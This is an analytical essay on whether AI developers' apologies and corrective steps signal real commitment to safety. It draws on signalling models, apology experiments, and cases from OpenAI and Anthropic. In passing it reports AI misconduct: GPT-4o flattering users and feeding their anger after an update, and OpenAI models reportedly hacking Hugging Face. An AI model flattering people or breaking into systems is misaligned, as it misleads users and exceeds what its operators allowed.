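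Most earlier experiments on corporate crises favoured apology. Fuoli and colleagues point out that these mainly concerned accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which cast doubt on the company's skill more than its honesty. The evidence in such cases also left little to deny. Some of the apologies were combined with other offers, as in a 1995 experiment where the company also offered to pay the victims' medical bills. Together, the two sets of results fit the pattern from the job interview fairly well.

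Tone also affects how people judge a denial. In an experiment reported in *Denial and Empathy* (2019), 240 students read about a boss who had acted dishonestly at the expense of staff. When the boss denied it but showed sympathy for their anger, the students rated the boss's integrity markedly higher, even though the sympathy added no information about whether the denial was true.

### Evidence for calling a failure an oversight

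A company that has acted dishonestly can confess, deny it, or apologise for a mistake instead. In the first interview study, the applicant's integrity was rated 2.73 when she confessed to deliberate fraud, 4.39 when she denied it, and 5.32 when she apologised for not knowing the rules. However, her perceived competence was lower after that apology (4.56) than after she denied fraud (5.62). Many companies would accept that trade, particularly if nobody seriously doubts their technical ability.

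In the experiment with the chief executive, how the failure was labelled could affect his integrity rating more than how he responded to it. After an apology, his rating was 2.43 points higher if he had not known about his contract than if he had. The largest gap between any two responses to the same failure was 1.10 points. However, the article pushed readers towards a conclusion by telling them that his critics and defenders agreed on what kind of failure it would be. Real companies' press offices also try to influence how readers judge a failure.

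An outsider should therefore not take a company's word for it that a lapse was an oversight. Four kinds of evidence can help:

- *Who knew.* Emails, test results or complaints from before the lapse show whether anyone had raised the problem. It also matters how senior the people who heard about it were.
- *Who signed.* A signature or formal approval shows that someone had the chance to stop the lapse. It does not show that they read what they signed.
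- *Who profited.* Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt a company and sometimes help it. If a company's mistakes nearly always help it, they are probably not all mistakes.
- *How long it lasted.* People usually correct an oversight soon after they notice it. If a company knows about a problem and leaves it alone, what began as a competence failure becomes an integrity failure.

None of these kinds of evidence is decisive alone. For example, a profitable error may still be careless, because a company has little reason to look for errors in its own favour. The evidence is stronger when several kinds agree.

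### GPT-4o's flattery

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged this behaviour. The company adjusted the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an older version on Monday.

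On 29 April OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It admitted that it "fell short" and listed improvements to training and testing, but gave no dates for them. It gave no indication in the post that anyone at the company had noticed a problem before the release. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called the post "relatively thin".

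OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the technical cause in some detail. The company trains its models by scoring their answers and reinforcing those that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new score and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy.

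The company also described a decision that it had left out on 29 April. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but its standard tests looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their responses with everyone else's. OpenAI released the update, and now wrote that "this was the wrong call". Willison (2025) was delighted with the new post and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

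The first explanation describes a purely technical error, while the second describes a judgement that people made after a vague warning. OpenAI volunteered the second explanation within a week of the release, when the first might well have satisfied most users, which makes the second more believable. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements but cannot easily tell whether such problems have blocked a launch.

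That November, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It differed from OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had specifically found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because people who tried it came back to ChatGPT more often.

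OpenAI's account and the employees' account could both be accurate if the tone team gave its warning outside the formal testing, but then OpenAI's wording gave readers the wrong impression. The accounts also differ on the motive. OpenAI wrote that users who tried the update liked it, whereas the employees described getting users to return, which is closer to a business goal.

The four kinds of evidence still point mostly to a competence failure. OpenAI withdrew the update after only a few days, which companies don't usually do with something they did on purpose. There is little sign that anyone wanted the model to flatter people to this degree. But OpenAI stood to gain if users came back more often, and some of its staff had warned it.

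The problem may also have been older than the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that in March Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored also dated from March, so the rollback may not have solved the whole problem.

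Internal records could show what the testers said and who heard it. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If those records include a clear written warning about sycophancy, the release would still be a misjudgement, but the explanation of 2 May would look much less candid.

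### OpenAI's exit agreements

The label is harder to accept for OpenAI's exit agreements. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

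The agreements raised a safety issue as well as an employment dispute, because they gave people who might know of broken commitments a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

Altman replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said that the provision should never have appeared in any of the company's documents, and that he was embarrassed and very sorry. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". His statement combined an apology with an excuse, and denied that OpenAI had ever carried out the threat.

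A few days later, Vox published documents that made the excuse harder to believe. The papers that set up OpenAI's equity arrangements, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave the company broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Other senior executives had signed exit papers under which departing employees had to agree to the terms to keep their equity. Vox also reported that the company had given some people only days to decide and had pressed those who asked for more time.

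Altman's signature does not prove that he lied. Chief executives sign long legal documents that they have not read closely, and having the power to cancel equity is different from threatening people with it. But his claim covered only his own knowledge, not the company's. People acting for the company drafted the terms, sent them out, and answered the employees who objected. The arrangement lasted for at least a year and protected the company and its leaders from criticism. Altman also said that staff had been revising the exit paperwork for about a month, so some people there had recognised the problem before the public did. This was an integrity failure for OpenAI as an organisation, but whether it was one for Altman personally remains uncertain.

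OpenAI corrected the problem better than it explained it. The company removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It told former employees in a letter that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their non-disparagement promises except where the company had made the same promise in return. Former employees could check the letter against the agreement they had signed instead of relying on Altman's post, and they could tell the public if it fell short. One gap remained, because equity in a private company is worth little to someone who is not allowed to sell it. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms as current ones.

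Later events have not supported the claim of an oversight. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other terms in OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so, and that it had already changed its exit process. In April 2025, former employee Todor Markov stated in a court filing that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. This is one person's judgement, and Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, but it is evidence from someone who was there at the time.

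### Anthropic's correction

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that signers had to keep secret. In early July, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum. He said the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said it now recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June.

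McCandlish added that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

The same four kinds of evidence apply here. Like OpenAI, Anthropic benefited from the silence of its former staff, and "unclear" understates the problem with agreements that led people to think they could not mention them. The company also started to remove the terms only after the scandal at OpenAI, and explained itself publicly only after Habryka raised the matter. In its favour, leavers who refused to sign stood to lose severance pay they had not yet received, not equity they had already earned. This difference matters because companies commonly ask for something in return for severance.

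Former employees could check part of this correction by saying that they had signed, and could check the claim about equity against their own contracts. However, Anthropic's promise not to enforce the terms was narrower than OpenAI's release, since it covered safety concerns but did not mention other criticism. Someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's management or business decisions would still have had to ask the company first, or decide for themselves whether the criticism counted as a safety concern.

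## How much information a free apology carries

Sam Altman could apologise for OpenAI's exit agreements in a short post on X. Releasing former employees from those agreements took more work and meant giving up leverage over them. The apology was cheap talk, the economists' term for a message whose sender gives up the same amount, usually nothing, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act whose burden a committed developer is more willing to accept than an indifferent one, so it helps outsiders tell them apart. Cheap talk can be sincere, but an insincere developer can send the same message just as easily.

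### Ho's model

In 2012 the economist Benjamin Ho published a model of when an apology reveals something about whoever makes it. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, set out a simple version with one firm and one customer. It has five steps:

1. The firm is either good or bad, meaning that it will on average serve the customer well or badly. The firm knows which it is. The customer has only an estimate, such as a 50% chance that the firm is good.
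2. Something goes wrong. The result depends partly on the firm and partly on luck, such as the weather, so good firms sometimes fail too.
3. The firm decides whether to apologise, which may cost it something.
4. The customer revises her estimate, taking into account both the failure and the firm's response.
5. She finds out how good the alternative is, such as a rival firm, and stays only if she thinks better of the firm she has.

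The firm apologises if the extra business is worth more than the apology costs, which is when π × [F(b₁) − F(b₀)] > κ. Here π is the profit from keeping the customer, κ is the cost of apologising, and F(b) is the chance that she stays when her estimate is b. Her estimate is b₁ if the firm apologises and b₀ if it does not. If keeping her is worth $100 and an apology would raise the chance of her staying from 60% to 70%, the apology is worth $10 to the firm, so the firm will apologise if doing so costs less than that.

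If a good firm and a bad one earn the same from a customer and pay the same to apologise, either both will apologise or neither will, and the customer learns nothing. When apologies are free and customers respond to them at all, every firm has a reason to apologise, so customers who realise this should stop responding.

An apology can separate good firms from bad ones if at least one of three conditions holds:

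- *Apologising is cheaper for good firms.* If the apology worth $10 costs a good firm $5 and a bad firm $15, only the good firm will make it.
- *The relationship is worth more to good firms.* Customers of a bad firm eventually notice and leave, so the firm earns less from each of them. If a customer is worth $200 to a good firm and $50 to a bad one, the same apology is worth $20 to one and $5 to the other. At a cost of $10, only the good firm will apologise.
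- *Good firms fail in different situations.* Imagine a careful railway that runs late only in heavy snow and a careless one that runs late in all weathers. Blaming the snow is free, but on most days the careless railway cannot do it without its passengers noticing the blue sky.

Halperin and colleagues consider the second condition the likeliest for firms with repeat customers.

An apology can be painful without meeting these conditions. In an article for general readers, Ho writes that an apology must be hard to make, and that public jeering makes a politician's or company's apology effective. His examples include Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, whose apologies over the company's handling of safety problems drew a lot of scorn. But scorn helps distinguish good firms from bad ones only if bad firms are less willing to put up with it. A bad firm with a valuable brand to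 protect may accept a week of ridicule as readily as a good one.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, worked out how much an apology between two people would have to cost. An offender gains an amount *e* from wronging someone once, and would gain *c* from each later round of cooperation. After each round there is a probability *w* of another, which makes the expected number of future rounds *w*/(1 − *w*). The model assumes that an exploitative offender will never pay more for forgiveness than the gain from a single wrong. An apology costing *a* therefore separates sincere offenders from exploitative ones when

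*e* < *a* < *c* × *w*/(1 − *w*).

For example, suppose a wrong earns the offender $10 and each round of cooperation earns $5. If the chance of another round is 80%, the offender can expect four more rounds, worth $20. A sincere offender would then pay $15 to be forgiven, but an exploitative one would not. If the chance is only 60%, the expected rounds are worth $7.50. No price works then, because any apology expensive enough to deter the exploitative offender is also too expensive for the sincere one.

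### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far an apology should move an outsider's opinion. Suppose a developer has broken a safety commitment, and an outsider who has taken this into account gives it a 50% chance of being committed. Suppose also that 95% of committed developers would apologise in this position, and so would 90% of indifferent ones.

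If 95 of 100 committed developers and 90 of 100 indifferent ones would apologise, then 95 of the 185 apologies, or about 51%, would come from committed developers. An apology would therefore raise an outsider's estimate that a developer is committed by about one percentage point, from 50% to 51%.

Now suppose that 80% of committed developers would pay for an expensive repair, but only 20% of indifferent ones would. With 100 developers of each kind, 100 would make the repair and 80 of those would be committed, so a repair raises the estimated chance that a developer is committed from 50% to 80%. The table also shows what to conclude when a developer neither apologizes nor makes the repair.

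| What the developer does | Committed developers (of 100) | Indifferent developers (of 100) | Chance that it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Does not apologise | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Makes the costly repair | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Does not make the repair | 20 | 80 | 20% |

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often each type of AI developer apologises or pays for repairs. The method is still useful because the outsider has to consider how an indifferent developer would have behaved. Even if nearly every committed developer would apologise, an apology is weak evidence of commitment if nearly every indifferent one would too.

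The absence of a free apology can be more informative than its presence. In the example, an apology raises the estimate by only one point, while its absence lowers it by 17, because nearly all developers apologize. This assumes that indifferent developers are more likely than sincere ones to keep quiet, which may not be true during a lawsuit.

The effect also depends on the outsider's initial estimate. The same costly repair would raise an estimate of 90% to only 97%, and an estimate of 10% to only 31%. Halperin and colleagues therefore predict that apologies will have the most effect early in a relationship, when the customer is still unsure about the firm.

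### Late rides with Uber

Halperin and colleagues tested the model on 1.5 million Uber customers in six of the company's largest markets in 2017. Several of the researchers worked for Uber at the time, although their contract gave nobody the right to review the paper in advance. They counted a ride as late if its delay was among the longest 5% in that city, which usually meant it arrived at least 10 to 15 minutes after Uber's first estimate. In their earlier analysis, customers who had a very late ride later spent 5–10% less than similar customers whose ride was on time.

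The researchers randomly divided the customers into eight groups. Half the groups got a $5 coupon for a future trip and half did not. Within each half, one group got no apology and the others got one of three messages, by email an hour after the ride:

- a basic apology, which said that the trip had taken longer than estimated and that this was "not ok";
- an apology that accepted blame for the bad estimate ("that's our fault");
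- an apology with a commitment, which said Uber was working hard to provide reliable arrival times.

They then tracked each customer's spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupons. The table compares each group with customers who received neither an apology nor a coupon.

| Email | Spending in first 7 days | Spending over 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Apology accepting blame | +0.6% | −0.6% |
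| Apology with commitment | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Apology accepting blame and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Apology with commitment and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The margins of error are between about 1 and 1.6 percentage points either way, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Apologies without a coupon had no reliable benefit in the first week. When the researchers combined the results for the three messages, the effect was significantly negative by day 84. Apologies with a coupon raised spending by about 1–2% at first, but the coupon alone did about as well.

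These effects are tiny. In the first week, customers who received nothing spent an average of $45.42, and those who received a coupon, an apology or both averaged only 23 to 32 cents more. One reason may be that customers opened only about 30% of the emails, so the effect on people who read an apology could be larger than the table shows.

The coupon's timing seemed to matter. In a separate Uber experiment, customers who received a $5 coupon at a random time spent less than those who received one straight after a late ride. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the random coupon had different terms. Customers could use it several times, but only within a week. But a study at Via, another ride company, also found that a coupon after a bad ride raised spending, while neither a random coupon nor a free apology made a significant difference. At Via, the benefit came from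 apologising for late pickups, not late arrivals.

Halperin and colleagues also apologised again to some customers who had a second or third late ride. Free apologies were still ineffective. A second apology with a coupon did no better than sending nothing after the second late ride, and a third reduced spending. The researchers suggest that customers take an apology as a promise of better service and resent the firm more when it fails again.

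The researchers also expected apologies to work worst after moderately late rides, which customers would blame on Uber, and better after extremely late ones, which customers would blame on traffic or a storm. The data roughly fitted this pattern, though mainly for customers who got coupons. The paper illustrates the theory with two bell curves of equal width, one for good firms and one for bad, but with such curves a longer delay always counts more heavily against the firm. The prediction follows only if extreme delays come mostly from causes that affect good and bad firms alike.

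The experiment measured how customers reacted, not whether Uber became more punctual. The researchers chose at random who received an apology, so receiving one was no evidence of Uber's intentions. They tested whether customers would behave as though it were. Late rides are also mild lapses, and usually failures of competence. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond if a company apologised for deliberately releasing a dangerous product, and even weaker evidence of what the company would do next.

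A free apology did better in another field experiment, run by Abeler and colleagues and discussed by Halperin and colleagues. Dissatisfied customers of a seller on an auction website were more likely to forgive after an apology than after an offer of money. Halperin and colleagues point out that changing a seller's rating costs a customer nothing, whereas Uber's customers had to spend money. The seller also offered the payment in exchange for a better rating, so it may have looked like a bribe.

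### Apologies that cost something to make

Uber's coupons cost the company money, but customers may simply have liked getting $5. Ohtsubo and Watanabe tried to separate these two explanations in three experiments with Japanese students.

In the first experiment, 60 students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary and returned it a week late. They thought the apology more sincere when the friend also bought them lunch. In the second experiment, with 77 students, the friend made sacrifices that did not benefit the victim, such as changing a flight to apologise sooner. The effect was at least as large.

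In the third experiment, 42 students learned that an anonymous partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. Each then received the handwritten message "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed that the partner had copied it from a list for free, and half believed that the partner had paid 500 yen to send it. The experimenter kept the fee, so the students gained nothing from it. Those who believed the partner had paid still judged the apology more sincere. When given a chance to complain, 7 of the 21 students who had received a free apology did so, compared with 1 of the 21 who had received a costly one. The one who complained about a costly apology wrote on the complaint form that the partner wouldn't really pay the fee.

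In a larger follow-up with 790 Japanese workers, Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) varied whether an imagined friend had caused trouble unknowingly, ambiguously or selfishly. In all three versions, a costly apology seemed more sincere than a free one and made the workers more willing to forgive. Cost correlated more strongly with perceived sincerity (0.43 to 0.48) than with forgiveness (0.21 to 0.30), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

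People evidently notice what an apology costs, as the model predicts. But nobody in these experiments chose to apologise: the friends and the partner who kept the 800 yen were imaginary. The experiments therefore don't show whether people who pay to apologise behave better afterwards than people who don't. If they don't, a rich company could easily fool an audience that is impressed by costly apologies.

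### When free words can be informative

In signalling theory, cheap talk can sometimes be informative. In one well-known case, which Ohtsubo and Watanabe mention, the speaker has little reason to lie because they want the same thing as the listener. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, one can believe the other's signal to go left because neither wants to crash.

Another exception is a relationship in which one lie ruins all later communication. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a model by Silk and colleagues that explains why female monkeys believe one another's peaceful grunts. Each monkey trusts the signal until it proves false and then ignores it for good. Honesty is the better strategy as long as future peace is worth more than one successful trick. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that this works as well after an offence. A victim who accepts a free apology and threatens to punish the next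 offence has just shown that they are reluctant to punish, so the offender may not believe the threat.

Conscience could also make a free apology informative. *On the Acceptance of Apologies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2010) reports an experiment based on this idea, with 356 participants at the University of Konstanz. Two players took turns answering an easy quiz question, such as which of four cities is the capital of Japan. A correct answer cost the player 40 points and gave the partner 120. The second player could therefore profit by deliberately answering wrong after the first had answered correctly. The second player could then write a message, and the first could pay to deduct points from the second as a punishment.

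A wrong answer might come from ignorance or selfishness. Participants solved about 85% of the questions when they had no reason to fail, so if half the second players tried to answer correctly and the other half failed on purpose, honest mistakes would make up only about 13% of the wrong answers. Failure at something easy is therefore suspicious, as when a company fails to publish a report it has already finished.

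Fischbacher and Utikal reasoned that a player who had made an honest mistake could say so truthfully, while a selfish player would have to lie. If people dislike lying, honest players should apologise more often than selfish ones, so an apology should give the victim some evidence that the harm was a mistake. In Ho's terms, apologising would be easier for the good type, who would not have to go against their conscience.

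Apologies were the most common kind of message. When the cause of a wrong answer was unclear, victims were less likely to punish players who apologised, but the punishments they did give were no lighter. In a version without quiz questions, where any harm was obviously deliberate, apologising led to more punishment than saying nothing.

However, the players apologised mainly when they feared punishment. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that the victims were naive to take apologies as a sign of remorse. That may be slightly too harsh, because a player who is sincerely sorry for an honest mistake also wants to avoid undeserved punishment. But if selfish players fear punishment just as much, victims can't use an apology to tell the two apart.

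Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, studied what happens after people break real promises. They anonymously paired 458 participants as investors and trustees. Each trustee promised to return a certain amount if the investor gave up a safe $5. If the investor agreed, the trustee received $20 and could return any amount, regardless of the promise. The researchers asked both how they felt, and only then announced a second round with the same partner. The trustee could send the investor a free message before that round began.

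Of the 191 trustees whose investors trusted them, 155 (81%) returned at least what they had promised. This is limited evidence for cheap talk, because 95% of all trustees had promised their investor a profit. An investor therefore could not easily use the promise to tell who would keep their word.

The other 36 trustees broke their promise. Those who felt guiltier about the first round were more likely to apologise, even after the researchers controlled for how far each had fallen short of the promise. Investors who received an apology were more likely to trust the trustee again. The apologies therefore carried some information about how guilty the trustees said they felt.

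However, guilt did not reliably predict better conduct. Among the 36 promise-breakers, the best predictor of behaviour in the second round was how far they had fallen short of their first promise. For each extra dollar they fell short the first time, they fell short by roughly another 70 to 80 cents the second time. Guiltier trustees came closer to keeping their new promise, by about 94 cents for each step on a five-point guilt scale, but with so few people this could easily have been chance. Schniter and Sheremeta suggest that investors could in principle use messages to predict behaviour, but they do not test this directly by comparing the later conduct of promise-breakers who apologised with that of those who did not.

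Readers may also mistake the wrong features of a message for signs of sincerity. In an experiment on written messages, *Promises and lies* found that readers were 41% more likely to trust a promise than empty talk, and more inclined to trust longer messages. Yet in Schniter and Sheremeta's experiment, trustees who had broken their promise and exploited the investor wrote an average of 19 words, while those who had treated the investor well wrote about 6. People who have done nothing wrong often have less to explain, but the two experiments used messages for different purposes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

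### From individuals to developers

A company's apology is probably less informative than a person's because its writers are less likely to feel guilty. In the laboratory, the person who broke the promise also wrote the message. At a large developer, the managers who approved a launch may leave the apology to lawyers and communications staff, who have nothing to feel guilty about. An executive who apologises under their own name is closer to the laboratory case, but may not know exactly what happened.

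A company may find it harder to lie about specific facts than about its regret, because more people know the facts. It was easy for Altman to claim that he had not known about OpenAI's exit terms, but documents with his signature soon made the claim harder to believe. A developer that expects leaks takes a risk by lying about who knew what, so a detailed account is somewhat more informative than an expression of regret.

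Shared interests can also make a developer's free statement believable. If a developer warns business customers that thieves have stolen their passwords, the customers should act immediately, since both sides want the passwords changed and the developer gains nothing by inventing the theft. Their interests diverge when the developer says it has learned its lesson about rushing safety tests, because it may profit from rushing the next tests too and would like everyone to believe that it won't rush them.

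The main difficulty in applying Ho's model to safety commitments is that customers may never find out which type of developer they are dealing with. An Uber passenger knows when a ride is late, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails will not notice that the developer skipped a test for dangerous capabilities, and the chatbot may be better value because the test was skipped. An indifferent developer can therefore keep its customers as long as a committed one, and has just as much to gain from placating them. The condition that Halperin and colleagues thought most likely to make apologies informative would then not hold.

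Even an expensive apology may not show that the offender values the relationship that matters. Ohtsubo and Watanabe treat sincerity as a measure of how much the offender values a particular relationship, not as a fixed trait. In a small follow-up experiment, students believed that their partner had treated two people equally badly, then paid to apologise to one and sent the other a free apology. Those who thought they had received the costly apology found it more sincere, although the partner was the same in both cases. By the same logic, a developer that gives its largest customers generous refunds after a security failure has shown that it values those customers, but it may still care very little about a promise to the public.

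Some evidence from companies supports giving weight to free admissions. Ho describes research by Lee and colleagues on annual reports, in which companies that accepted responsibility for poor earnings had higher share prices a year later than companies that did not. Ho notes that this is only a correlation. Managers may be more willing to accept blame when they already know that the problem is easy to fix. The admission would then predict a recovery without causing it, which would still be useful to an investor. But share prices measure business performance, and a developer can prosper for years while breaking its safety commitments.

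Ho's work with Elaine Liu on doctors illustrates how an apology can change what people do without telling them much. When Ho wrote, 36 US states had passed laws to encourage doctors to apologise by preventing patients from using the apology against them in court. The laws made apologising less risky, which in Ho's model should make each apology less informative. Yet malpractice claims fell by 16–18%, and cases settled 19–20% faster. Many patients sue out of anger, and an apology may calm them even if careless doctors are as likely to offer one as careful doctors. Fewer lawsuits may be reason enough for a hospital to encourage apologies, but a patient choosing a surgeon would still need to know the surgeon's results.

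Employees may be the audience that fits Ho's model best. Over months, they see whether managers give the safety team the promised time and computing power, and they can leave for a rival if managers do not. An indifferent developer should expect to lose its safety-minded staff eventually, so it has less reason than a committed one to spend money to keep them. Employees can therefore test an apology at a staff meeting by asking for something that managers would grant only if they expected those staff to stay.

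## Which costs make a corrective step credible

A correction can cost a lot and still reveal little about the developer. Suppose thieves nearly copy a developer's most valuable model, and the company spends $100 million on better security. A developer indifferent to safety would do the same, because the model is worth far more. Now suppose a developer spends $5 million to find out whether its model could help someone poison a water supply, although no customer or regulator has asked. An indifferent developer probably wouldn't, so the $5 million is better evidence of commitment than the $100 million. How much more willing a committed developer is to bear a cost than an indifferent one depends on the kind of cost and on what the developer gets in return.

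### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts a signal's costs by when the sender incurs them and whether their size depends on what the sender does later. Quek, a political scientist, studies how countries make threats believable, but his scheme also fits a company's promises.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | A developer's version |
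|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Giving up two weeks of training time |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some or all of it | Building a secure facility that makes promised safety tests cheaper |
| Instalment | Later | No | Monitoring every training run for years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Agreeing to refund customers if it skips a promised test |

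One action can involve several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. Reducible costs are the least intuitive kind. In one of Quek's examples, someone packs their bags after a quarrel before threatening to move out. The threat is more believable because part of the work of leaving is already done.

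A sunk cost shows that a developer was willing to pay at the time, but gives it no reason to keep its promise afterwards, because the money is gone either way. Tied hands and reducible costs do give it a reason, because breaking the promise would leave it worse off than keeping it. With instalments, the developer may stop paying. Quek points out that instalments may therefore need tied hands to support them, such as a contract or law that penalises stopping.

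In December 2017, Quek tested how believable each kind of cost makes a threat. He recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed land. Each participant read about only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the reducible version with a cost of 10, for example, X had already incurred the cost and would recover all of it if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

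| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For every kind of cost except instalments, people believed the threat more when the cost was high than when there was none. The difference for instalments could easily be chance. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. Quek thinks the other kinds may have failed at low cost because a half-hearted signal suggests that the sender was unwilling to pay for a bigger one. If so, a developer that makes a token donation to safety research after a serious lapse may gain no more trust than one that only apologises.

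The table doesn't reliably show which kind of cost works best. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable in every row, yet the scores in the first column differ by as much as 1.34 points. That difference is larger than the increase from a high cost in every row except the last, so the wording of the scenarios must have affected the scores a lot.

These participants also judged an invented country, so their answers can't show whether senders who pay are more likely to follow through. Quek's earlier experiment, from 2016, comes closer. Players randomly given more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying was a real sign of resolve, but their opponents were no more likely to back down when they paid.

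### What CSET said about OpenAI and Anthropic

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples included public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (instalments) and investment in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs). The paper defines costly signals somewhat loosely, as statements or actions whose sender loses something by backing down. This definition fits tied hands well, but sunk costs stay the same whether or not the sender backs down.

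The paper was mainly for policymakers, but one of its three case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a detailed report on the model's risks and the company's tests. The CSET researchers thought the card had largely failed to signal a commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's popularity had led competitors to rush or skip their safety reviews, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products out faster.

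Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. According to the paper, quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, this showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. Anthropic could stop incurring that cost at any time by releasing Claude.

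Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the paper had put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation, according to a New York Times report summarised by Futurism. That November, Toner and three other directors removed Altman, who returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Directors don't usually criticise their own company and praise its competitor in print, so the paper's judgement is more believable than if an Anthropic director had written it.

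After three years, both examples look weaker. Publishing a system card was better evidence of a developer's commitment when few developers did it. Now that most large developers have promised safety reports with their major models, publishing one does little to distinguish a committed developer from an indifferent one.

Anthropic's later conduct has been mixed. A critic whose case appears in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as being at the frontier. In February 2026, it also removed its promise to pause.

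But in April 2026, Anthropic again held back a model. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but judged the model too capable at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic had much more revenue to lose by then than in 2022, so this was stronger evidence of caution than the delay CSET had praised. It was not conclusive, because releasing a powerful hacking tool to everyone would also have risked lawsuits and government action. The original delay was evidence of how Anthropic weighed speed against caution when it was small, but it could not guarantee that the company would keep weighing them the same way.

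### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face the month before, though Astra was not involved.

On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, it was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Many research jobs involving Astra remained paused until they met stricter security rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any of its development over safety.

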